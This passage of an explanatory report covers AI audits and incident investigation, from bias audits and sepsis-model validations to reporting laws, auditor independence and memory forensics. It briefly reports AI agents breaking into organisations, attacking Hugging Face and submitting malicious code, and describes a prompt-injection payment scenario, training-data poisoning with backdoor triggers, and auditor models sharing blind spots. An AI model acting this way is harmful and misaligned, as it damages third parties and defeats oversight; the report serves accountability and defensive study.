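Poor photographs were one possible cause, since the European parliaments tended to publish sharper pictures. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose 437 photographs had good resolution, consistent lighting and a wide range of skin types. There, Microsoft's software made no errors on men or lighter-skinned women but mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Only about 27 of the photographs showed lighter-skinned women, so by the 3/n bound the true error rate for them could be as high as about 10%, still well below 23.8%.

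Photo quality therefore couldn't fully explain the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the training data contained too few faces with certain shapes or styles that tend to go with darker skin. They couldn't check, because they could only submit pictures and read the labels.

Their audit had visible effects. All three companies released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the audit on the same faces in *Actionable Auditing* and found that the companies' overall error rates had fallen by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, mislabelled 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

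The contrast suggests that naming companies publicly made them act, but it doesn't prove it. The first audit didn't measure Amazon and Kairos, so the two audits can't show whether those two companies had been improving as well. The three named companies could also have tuned their software to the test faces, which anyone could download by then. New faces would have tested the repair better.

### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

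American hospitals use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex illnesses. According to industry estimates, these scores cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used.

Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital and studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. To test the claim that the score identified the patients with the greatest health needs, the auditors compared it with diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings.

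At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The auditors then simulated a fairer selection by repeatedly replacing a healthier White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the next pair were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5% of the group.

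The score didn't use race. The auditors could see that its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, which it did about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, the next year's costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But hospitals spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of costs underestimated how ill Black patients were.

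To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. When the model predicted total costs, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black. This share rose to 21.0% for avoidable costs, such as those from emergency visits, and 26.7% for active chronic conditions.

Doctors could have corrected the problem, because the hospital also asked them to consider patients with scores above the 55th percentile, but they corrected little of it. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that filled the same places at random from patients with similar scores.

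Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new prediction target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The trial used stored data, so it shows that the repair could work but not how it would perform in hospitals.

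### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. In 2018, Epic, an electronic health records company, released a model that warns hospital staff which patients may develop sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic's fact sheet put the model's AUC at 76% to 83%, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. AUC here is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't.

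*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested this claim on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 63%. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% at the alert threshold the hospital had chosen. In every 1,000 stays, about 70 patients had sepsis and the model raised alerts for about 180. Roughly 23 of those alerts were right, and 47 patients with sepsis got no alert.

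Epic disputed the audit on several grounds, including, in a statement quoted by TechTarget, that the auditors had chosen a threshold that "casts a wide net" and would produce more false positives. But the threshold was within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more cases than the two thirds it already missed. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which covers every possible threshold.

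Epic also argued that the model would likely have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The auditors had counted a similar benefit and called it small, because the model caught only 7% of patients with sepsis whom a clinician had missed. Since 183 is about 7% of the roughly 2,700 stays with sepsis, the two sides appear to be describing the same patients. Whether the benefit is large depends on how much staff time the false alarms took.

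Epic also objected that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. This is reasonable if the claim is that the model works well after tuning, but a hospital that installs it and picks a recommended threshold needs to know how it performs in that setup. Epic also cited a sample of 11,500 patients in which its system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. A reduction in deaths would matter more than any AUC, but an association alone can't show that the model's alerts caused it.

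The most important disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the auditors accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but he considered its definition of sepsis, which was based on billing codes, imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Hospitals also bill differently, so a model trained on billing codes may learn some of those differences.

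Later work pointed to a more specific cause. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that Jenna Wiens and colleagues at Michigan found the model was right 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% with only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only predictions from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that some of the data reflected doctors' own suspicions. If so, the model was often warning doctors about patients they were already worried about.

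Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the new version uses Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis based on organ damage and suspected infection. Epic said the definition didn't exist when it built the first model.

### Two audits of the new version

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested whether the new version was better than the old one, using 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Each system had trained the new version further on its own past patients. The new version raised the alerts while the old one kept running in the background, so the auditors could compare the two versions' scores for the same patients.

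The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. With thresholds set so that the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within 12 hours.

The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. Wong, Currey and colleagues suspect that the model is better at recognising sepsis that begins before patients reach the hospital. This fits the model's AUC being lowest at Michigan, where only 39% of cases began in the emergency department, but the four systems also differed in many other ways. A comparison by age, sex, race and ethnicity showed no major differences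 beyond those associated with how common sepsis was in each group.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues audited the new version before the Mass General Brigham hospitals decided whether to use it (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). They trained it on about 250,000 earlier encounters, then ran it on 198,494 new ones from March to August 2024 without showing anyone the scores. They compared the same scores with each of three official definitions of sepsis.

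| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The last column summarises the share of the model's alerts that would be correct across the possible thresholds, which tends to be higher when sepsis is more common. The model did best on Sepsis-3 by this measure but on SEP-1 by AUC. Someone could therefore make the model look better or worse by choosing which definition and measure to report, even if every number were accurate.

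The overall AUC of 0.89 also hides differences between groups of patients. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, only 0.3% of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for nearly three quarters of the Sepsis-3 cases, the AUC was 0.75. Sepsis is easy to distinguish from a minor injury, but doctors need more help identifying which seriously ill patients have it.

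The two audits have conflicting results on whether the new version still depends on doctors' suspicions. Wong, Currey and colleagues measured its performance before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis, and found that the AUC fell by at most 0.02. Dutta and colleagues used a different method and found that it fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Any hospital that wants early warnings should therefore check this with its own patients.

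### When both sides' measures are correct

An auditor and a vendor can disagree about whether a system is fair even when both have calculated correctly, because they use different definitions of fairness. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. ProPublica showed that the score violated equalised odds, which requires that, among people with the same true outcome, each prediction is equally common in every group. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that its score was calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group.

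A score can satisfy one measure and fail the other. In a hypothetical case, a score marks 75 of 100 people in group A as high-risk, and 45 of them reoffend, as do 5 of the remaining 25. In group B, it marks 25 of 100 people as high-risk, and 15 of them reoffend, as do 15 of the remaining 75. The score is calibrated, because 60% of high-risk people and 20% of the others reoffend in both groups. But among people who never reoffend, it marks 30 of 50 in group A as high-risk (60%) and only 10 of 70 in group B (14%).

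More data wouldn't settle this, because mathematicians have proved that a score can't satisfy both measures except in special cases, such as when its predictions are perfect or both groups reoffend at the same rate. The choice depends on which error matters more. Someone who would never reoffend has good reason to care about the 60%, while a judge reading a score may care more that it means the same thing for everyone.

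Obermeyer and colleagues chose calibration because hospitals gave extra care to everyone above a certain score. The health score passed when they tested it against costs but failed when they tested it against illness. An auditor should therefore state both the measure and the outcome before seeing the results, and explain how each relates to the decision people make with the system.

### Missing outcomes and changing systems

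Auditors often can't find the true outcome for every case. If a bank refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. An auditor can at least report how much the missing cases could change the error rate. Suppose the auditor knows the outcome for 80 of 100 cases, and the system got 24 of those 80 wrong. The error rate among known cases is 30%, but the rate over all 100 could be as low as 24%, if the system got the other 20 right, or as high as 44%, if it got them all wrong.

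The sepsis audits used a version of Sepsis-3 that counts a patient only if a doctor took a culture and gave antibiotics. If the model and the doctors both missed a patient's sepsis, the audit therefore recorded the lack of an alert as correct. Having doctors review a random sample of records, including those of untreated patients, would reveal some of these cases. Dutta and colleagues had 35 records reviewed to check their definitions and computer queries. Even if the review found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 8%.

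Excluding cases can also make a result look better. On Epic's advice, Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour and had no blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable at that point. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a model that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the total.

A deployed system can also change the outcomes an auditor is trying to measure. If an alert makes a doctor order a culture and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the alert looks more accurate. The alert can also look less accurate, if early treatment prevents the organ damage that the definition of sepsis requires. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less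 likely but doesn't rule out a small one.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores and keeping the version and settings unchanged. They found no decline in weekly performance. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to test both versions silently, but the hospitals were relying on the alerts to care for patients. A silent audit is easier to run before a hospital depends on the system.

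An audit's results can become outdated even if the model stays the same. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alerts jumped when COVID-19 arrived, although the hospitals had fewer patients. An audit finished a few months earlier would have been a poor guide to how much work the alerts would create for staff that spring. If the model is an online service, the company can also update it during an audit. To detect such changes, auditors can record the date and model version for every query and repeat some early queries at the end, but a company that recognises an auditor can still send her answers that other users wouldn't get.

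### How access affected the explanations

All five audits measured how well a system worked. They differed much more in how far they could explain the errors.

| Audit | What the auditors could use | How far they explained the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Buolamwini and Gebru | A public interface and their own photographs | Photo quality wasn't the full cause; they suspected the training data |
| Obermeyer and colleagues | Inputs, scores, the training target and health records | The model predicted costs instead of illness; changing the target reduced the bias |
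| Wong, Otles and colleagues | Scores and health records at one hospital | They suspected Epic's definition of sepsis; later work suggested that the model reflected doctors' suspicions |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Scores from both versions in four health systems | The place where sepsis began might explain the differences between hospitals |
| Dutta and colleagues | A model they had trained locally, and health records | The results depended on the definition of sepsis and the mix of patients |

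Obermeyer and colleagues explained the failure they found more fully than the other auditors did, and they had unusually good access. They could see the model's inputs, its scores and what its developers had trained it to predict, and they had a separate measure of what hospitals wanted to know. If they had known only the model's scores, they could still have shown that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, but they would have had to guess why.

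Auditors sometimes need more than a model's formula. Epic said administrators at its customers' hospitals could see the full formula and inputs of its sepsis model. But the best clue to the model's weakness came from testing it on data from before doctors had acted, which required records showing when each order was made.

Health records are private, so an audit that relies on them is harder for outsiders to check. Buolamwini and Gebru could offer their photographs to anyone who wanted to repeat the test, but Obermeyer and colleagues could publish only their code and an artificial dataset that resembled the real one. Outsiders had another reason to believe the result because the manufacturer confirmed the fault in its own product by analyzing data from 3.7 million patients.

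## Surveys of audit practice and the rules on access and reporting

Outsiders can examine all five of those audits because the auditors published them. Most auditors don't publish their work, and many aren't allowed to. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) asked 43 auditors for a link to their work. Seven linked to some documentation, and only four linked to any results. To learn about unpublished audits, researchers have to ask the people who carry them out.

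### Who audits, and what they can see

Costanza-Chock and colleagues listed 438 people at 189 organisations involved in auditing AI systems. They interviewed ten leading figures and sent a survey to contacts at every organisation. They received 152 replies, a response rate of 35% if everyone on the list got the survey. Most replies came from the US, the UK and the EU, and only 56 came from people who had worked on an audit.

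The survey separates three kinds of auditor. First-party auditors work for the company that owns the system, second-party auditors are its contractors, and third-party auditors have no contract with it. No first-party auditor reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, but 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors did. The groups were very small. Only 11 third-party auditors took part, so the 50% represents at most five people.

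The auditors with the best access were often the least free to publish. Half of the third-party auditors always disclosed their results, while 30% of other auditors could do so half the time or less. Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe two companies that sell software for screening job applicants and paid to have it audited. Pymetrics let its auditors publish their full method and results, but its own employees were among the co-authors, and other researchers objected when it advertised the work as a third-party audit. HireVue required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading its auditor's final report, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the report.

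Companies often didn't act on audit findings. Of the auditors surveyed, 80% had recommended changes that the company never made, and 28 of 43 said they lacked a commitment from companies to fix problems by a set date. Some companies preferred not to look for problems because, as one internal auditor put it, "we're going to find a problem, then we're gonna have to fix it". Others hoped they would be safer in court if they didn't know their models discriminated.

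Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, studied audit practice through the tools auditors use. They spoke to 35 practitioners at 24 organisations in 27 interviews, starting with people they knew and following up referrals, so the sample has no response rate. They also collected 390 tools, mostly Western and in English. By their count, 184 of these helped auditors set standards and 116 helped them measure performance. Only 12 gave auditors controlled access to a company's models or data, and two helped them explain their results to the public.

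Companies built three quarters of the access tools and could withdraw them or raise their price, as Reddit and Twitter did. Some companies also asked auditors to state their purpose before granting access, which makes it easier for a company to recognise auditors' queries and answer them differently from other users' queries.

One civil society auditor wished for "something to force people to give me their data". A journalist disagreed, saying that inside access can be a trap because the company decides how much a visitor sees, and preferred to collect a system's outputs from outside. This objection is about who controls the evidence, so it doesn't conflict with the technical case for seeing a model's weights.

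### Attacks that companies know about

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether anyone had ever circumvented their systems. They recruited participants first from their own contacts and then by direct message in online communities. This survey, too, had no fixed list from which to calculate a response rate.

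Twenty-four people (17.3%) said yes. When asked what had happened, only five of them (3.6% of the sample) described an attack on machine learning:

- Three described inputs that misled a model. Two of these involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the people reporting them doubted that anyone had done it on purpose.
- Two described corrupted training. In one case, workers who were labelling data feared that automation would take their jobs, and stalled or sabotaged the labelling.

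The other 19 answers described data breaches or ordinary computer crime, such as hijacked processing power, or were too vague to classify. Attacks on machine learning seemed rare compared with ordinary security problems, and about half of the respondents thought their own risk over the next year was low or very low.

The sample could bias the survey's estimate of how common attacks are in either direction. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they knew too little, had never encountered the problem or thought it irrelevant to them. If many others did the same, the estimate is too high. Another person declined for confidentiality reasons, and refusals like that would make the estimate too low.

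Practitioners also can't report attacks that nobody noticed. The two organisations that hadn't noticed Anthropic's models breaking in could honestly have reported no attacks in this survey.

Grosse and colleagues checked the reliability of their survey answers by including an invented threat among the real ones, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it as less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. The survey of auditors also relies on answers that are hard to verify. Nineteen of 46 auditors said it was critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, and two supplied documents showing that they had done so. Confidentiality may explain some of the difference, but the answers don't show which auditors were being discreet and which were exaggerating.

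Both 2022 surveys predate ChatGPT, and more recent evidence comes mainly from workshops. NIST held three in 2025 on how organisations monitor AI systems after release, and combined them with a literature review (NIST, 2026). According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*, the problems included logs scattered across different computers, few ways to share information about incidents, and too few specialists. Workshops are a good way to identify such problems, but not to estimate what share of organisations has each one.

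### New York City's hiring law

A government can make audits compulsory if companies avoid them because they fear the results. New York City passed the first US law of this kind for hiring software in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use such software to screen applicants or choose people for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it.

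The auditor calculates the share of each group that the software selects, then divides each share by the highest one. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The city requires these ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined, so an audit could reveal a gap like the one that Buolamwini and Gebru found for darker-skinned women. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.25 still complies.

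Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law requiring these reports and notices covers only software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its software does that. An employer with no report may use no such software, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be ignoring it, and an outsider can't tell which.

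The city had powers that the students lacked but made little use of them. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had checked 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17. The department relied on complaints from the public, but the city's helpline misrouted three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring software. Applicants who haven't been told about the software are also unlikely to complain about it.

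The law makes public some information that employers would otherwise have kept private. Its main weakness is that employers decide whether there is anything to audit, and the Comptroller's review suggests that the city rarely questioned their decisions.

### Degrees of independence

New York's rules bar auditors who helped to build or use the software, or who have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor, but they let the employer or vendor choose and pay the auditor. Costanza-Chock and colleagues call the law's audits third-party, although this arrangement makes the auditor a second party by their own definitions. The city sets the main questions by prescribing which ratios to calculate, and the employer publishes the summary, so an auditor can count as independent without controlling either.

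*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes replacing the single word with three grades. The paper is about audits of AI agents, which are increasingly done with the help of other agents.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the system | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own operators | The same model and surrounding software | The system itself |
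| 1 | Another team with the same bosses | A different version of the model, or some of the software | The operator or the supplier |
| 2 | An outside firm that the company pays | At most a cloud provider | The supplier, but only before the records were sealed |
| 3 | A third party such as a regulator, with enforceable access | No trained component | Only someone who had broken the secure hardware or the proof system |

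An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An audit in which a regulator's auditor runs the company's model on the company's own account of events therefore gets a 0.

The middle column matters because two systems built on the same model tend to miss the same things. Suppose a company's purchasing agent misses one fault in ten, and so does an auditing agent built on the same model. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of these misses have a shared cause. Both agents then miss 9% of all faults for that reason, and coincidental misses add almost nothing to this figure. The auditing agent therefore catches only about 10% of the faults the purchasing agent missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander also assume that an internal team reports only 60% of what it finds, so only 5.9% of the faults the purchasing agent missed are both caught and reported.

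Adding more auditors of the same kind would barely help, because they would all miss the shared 9%. If a single auditor's misses were independent of the purchasing agent's, only 1% of faults would escape both. Hiring an outside firm that uses the same model raises the 5.9% to just 8.9%. A regulator's auditor with grade 3 in every column would catch and report 86% of the missed faults of this kind.

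Ghanem and Al-Bander chose these inputs and measured none of them on a working agent, so the percentages only illustrate the argument and shouldn't be used for budgeting. They do cite one measurement that supports the general idea, in which nine language models from seven families, used as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes. Buying models from different suppliers therefore helps less than one would expect from the number of suppliers. For this reason, the top grade requires ordinary code to repeat the most important checks where possible.

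Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that taking the lowest grade assumes a 2 in one column is as good as a 2 in another, which is not guaranteed. Splitting one level into two would change some audits' grades even if the audits themselves stayed the same. Reading the three grades separately is safer.

The grades also don't measure whether the evidence is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that checked its own records of 3,413 public web addresses. It excluded 82 because the software might have saved only part of the page, and 74 had stopped at the same size limit. A digital signature on a partial record would prove that nobody had altered it, but the rest of the page would still be missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state what it covers, what it leaves out and whether the recording finished.

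The first column combines several powers that can belong to different parties. A regulator might appoint and pay an auditor but let the company remove passages before publication or block publication entirely. Anyone reading an audit therefore also needs to know who paid for it, who chose the questions, who could remove material and who decided whether to publish.

### What the law makes companies record and report

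Investigators depend on the records that other people chose to keep. The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetimes, and companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't list what most logs must contain. It classifies software that scores people for loans as high-risk, so the bank's loan model would need such logs, but its payment assistant probably wouldn't. Under an amendment, these duties begin in December 2027 for systems like the loan model and in August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

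The Act also requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. Suppliers usually have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 if someone has died and two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The supplier must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system, even to repair it, in any way that could affect a later search for the cause.

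A separate part of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to record serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, counts only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

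California officials said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The public heard about this and similar incidents mostly because developers, victims and government testers chose to disclose them.

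GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of serious incidents, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace actions back to the agent that took them. Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they made them. To encourage early and candid reports, governments would try out "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies from some of the consequences of reporting.

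The case for reporting agents' near misses is strong because the harm an agent causes can depend on luck. In UK AISI's test, a maintainer prevented any damage by refusing malicious code from an agent, but the agent had behaved just as badly as if he had accepted it. A rule that required reports only after damage would not cover this incident.

### What counts as an incident

Near misses are also harder to define than deaths. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and defines an incident as any event that caused or could have caused harm. As of July 2025, there was no agreed definition of an AI incident.

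In October 2026, three US agencies, including NIST, published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, with a narrower definition of an incident. The practices use the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, an "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. A near miss stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

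"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker told the agent to take. If the bank's assistant sends money to a thief because of hidden text in an invoice, it has followed an instruction, so the payment isn't a control incident. The payment would be a control incident if the assistant invented a reason for it without any such text. The distinction helps investigators separate a hijacked agent from one that misbehaved by itself. They may not know which they have until the investigation is over, so a company would do better to preserve the same evidence in both cases.

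The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want operators to keep the model's weights and its training, testing and deployment environments for as long as an investigation needs them. They also want operators to have outside auditors assess their controls, and to share details of incidents and near misses with the government.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company objects that the NIST document mainly addresses developers, although the organisations their agents broke into weren't training or testing anything. He also says that the monitoring it describes leaves out login and permission records. His company sells security services, but the point is sound, because a victim's own logs are evidence that neither the agent nor its developer wrote.

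NIST addressed the subject again in November 2026, in a report on a workshop it had held in May with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov lists several shortcomings of ordinary methods for handling computer incidents. Network monitoring may not detect hidden instructions or a change in a model's behaviour. Cutting off one computer may not stop an agent that has access to many services. And because a model can respond differently under similar conditions, investigators may be unable to reproduce the failure.

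NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, one part of the update would cover attacks on AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended harm. The plan sets no deadlines. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September would create a five-member federal board that could investigate major incidents but not regulate.

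Participants in the workshop were also inconsistent about records. Investigators need prompts, outputs and a list of the tools an agent used, but these may contain private information that a company is supposed to protect. The bank's logs, for example, would include its customers' invoices. Much of the evidence may also belong to somebody else, such as the model's supplier or the cloud company that runs it. The participants therefore wanted customers' contracts to include audit rights, notice of incidents and promises to keep evidence. The bank has to negotiate these terms before it signs, because a supplier under suspicion has little reason to agree to them later.

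## Reconstructing an incident from records

After an incident, an investigator has to work with whatever records exist, and their owners may not show her all of them. She collects evidence, preserves it so that nobody can credibly claim it has changed, analyses it to find the cause, and reports what she found and how sure she is.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun apply these four phases to their case of the financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's supplier, the advisory firm that uses it and a regulator each investigate.

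| Phase | Supplier (white-box) | Advisory firm (grey-box) | Regulator (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Weights, fine-tuning data and training settings, as well as running records | Logs, prompts, client histories, the document store and records of tool calls | Reported outputs, and whatever the firm hands over |
| Preservation | Signed copies of the weights and data | A frozen copy of the document store and time-stamped exports of the logs | Transcripts and the reported version name |
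| Analysis | Links the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples | Finds that the suspect document alone doesn't reproduce the steering, and that the transaction checks ran as configured | Shows with a stand-in model that the harm was systematic, but can't tell whether the model or its inputs caused it |
| Confidence reported | High | Medium | Low |

The firm then files a report that combines its own findings with the supplier's and grades each claim. The poisoned data gets a high grade, and the route through the firm's own software gets a medium one. The behaviour seen from outside gets a low grade because the supplier has since changed the model.

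Dehghantanha and Homayoun invented the case, so the grades only illustrate their argument. They acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated their process on a set of real investigations.

The supplier's high grade is the most doubtful because it depends on training-data attribution, which estimates which training examples contributed to an output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves treat attribution as an indicator, not automatic proof. Staeves and colleagues sorted the questions investigators are likely to ask by whether established techniques can answer them, and concluded that working out how particular data affected a model requires techniques that don't exist yet.

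The supplier could also be at fault. In the invented case, it finds a fault in its own fine-tuning data, but a real supplier might prefer to blame the firm's documents, and the firm couldn't check. The firm's own finding is narrower but easier to verify. It rules out the suspect document as the only cause and rules out a malfunction in the transaction checks, but someone could still have configured those checks too loosely.

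### What disappears first

Digital investigators usually collect the evidence that will disappear soonest before anything else. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this "order of volatility" to AI systems, from the most fleeting evidence to the most durable:

| Evidence | What it contains | When an investigator can get it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory | Intermediate calculations on the chips that run the model | Usually only with tools installed before the incident |
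| 2. Context window | The full text the model received, including the system prompt and retrieved documents | Only if the software logged it |
| 3. Traffic in transit | Requests, answers and commands on their way to tools | Only if someone was already capturing it |
| 4. Host memory | The current state of the agent's software | By copying the computer's memory, though current tools handle AI software poorly |
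| 5. Serving logs | Requests, responses and routing decisions | If logging was on |
| 6. Document store | The documents the model searches | At any time, but a copy shows only the moment of copying |
| 7. Agent records | Saved tool calls and the agent's own notes | If the agent's software saves them |
| 8. Weights | The trained model, including versions saved during training | At any time, for whoever holds them |
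| 9. Training history | The training data and how the developer used it | At any time, but usually only from the developer |

The best evidence about the bank's £480 payment is the context window, because it would show whether hidden instructions reached the model. If the bank didn't log the context window, the investigator can look for the invoice in the customer's inbox, but the customer may have deleted it. If the model itself was faulty, the best evidence may be the training data, which the supplier will still have next year.

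The customer who lost the money had no way to record the context window and has no right to see the training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that, in general, short-lived evidence is available mainly to people who prepared for an incident, and durable evidence mainly to people who built the model.

The order is only a guide. If clerks edit the document store every hour, it may change long before the bank deletes its logs.

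### Recovering a model from memory

Weights are normally easy to preserve, but some models keep learning after release, so the manufacturer's copy differs from the one that failed. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) considers a self-driving car whose model has kept training on the road and then misreads a traffic sign. The paper's tool, AiP, rebuilds the car's own model from copies of the car's main memory and of the memory on its graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic.

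The difficulty is that GPU memory holds the weights as long runs of numbers with nothing to mark where one layer ends and the next begins. AiP therefore works in four steps:

1. It searches main memory for the software object that represents the whole model.
2. It follows that object's references to each layer and notes how many weights the layer should have and in what arrangement.
3. It uses this description to find the right numbers in either memory, and discards leftover blocks that the software no longer uses.
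4. It loads the numbers into an empty model with the same structure on the investigator's computer.

Oygenblik and colleagues tested AiP on 30 models, covering three versions each of two common software frameworks. AiP recovered every weight, and each rebuilt model was exactly as accurate as the original. Recovery took between 74 seconds and almost six hours.

They also copied the memory of an image classifier every five minutes while it trained, and began feeding it poisoned images just before the fifth copy. The attacker's trigger almost never worked in the first four copies, so an investigator with only those would have found no sign of the attack. The trigger worked 97.9% of the time in the fifth copy and 97.4% of the time in the last, after training had returned to clean images. The model's accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 95% throughout.

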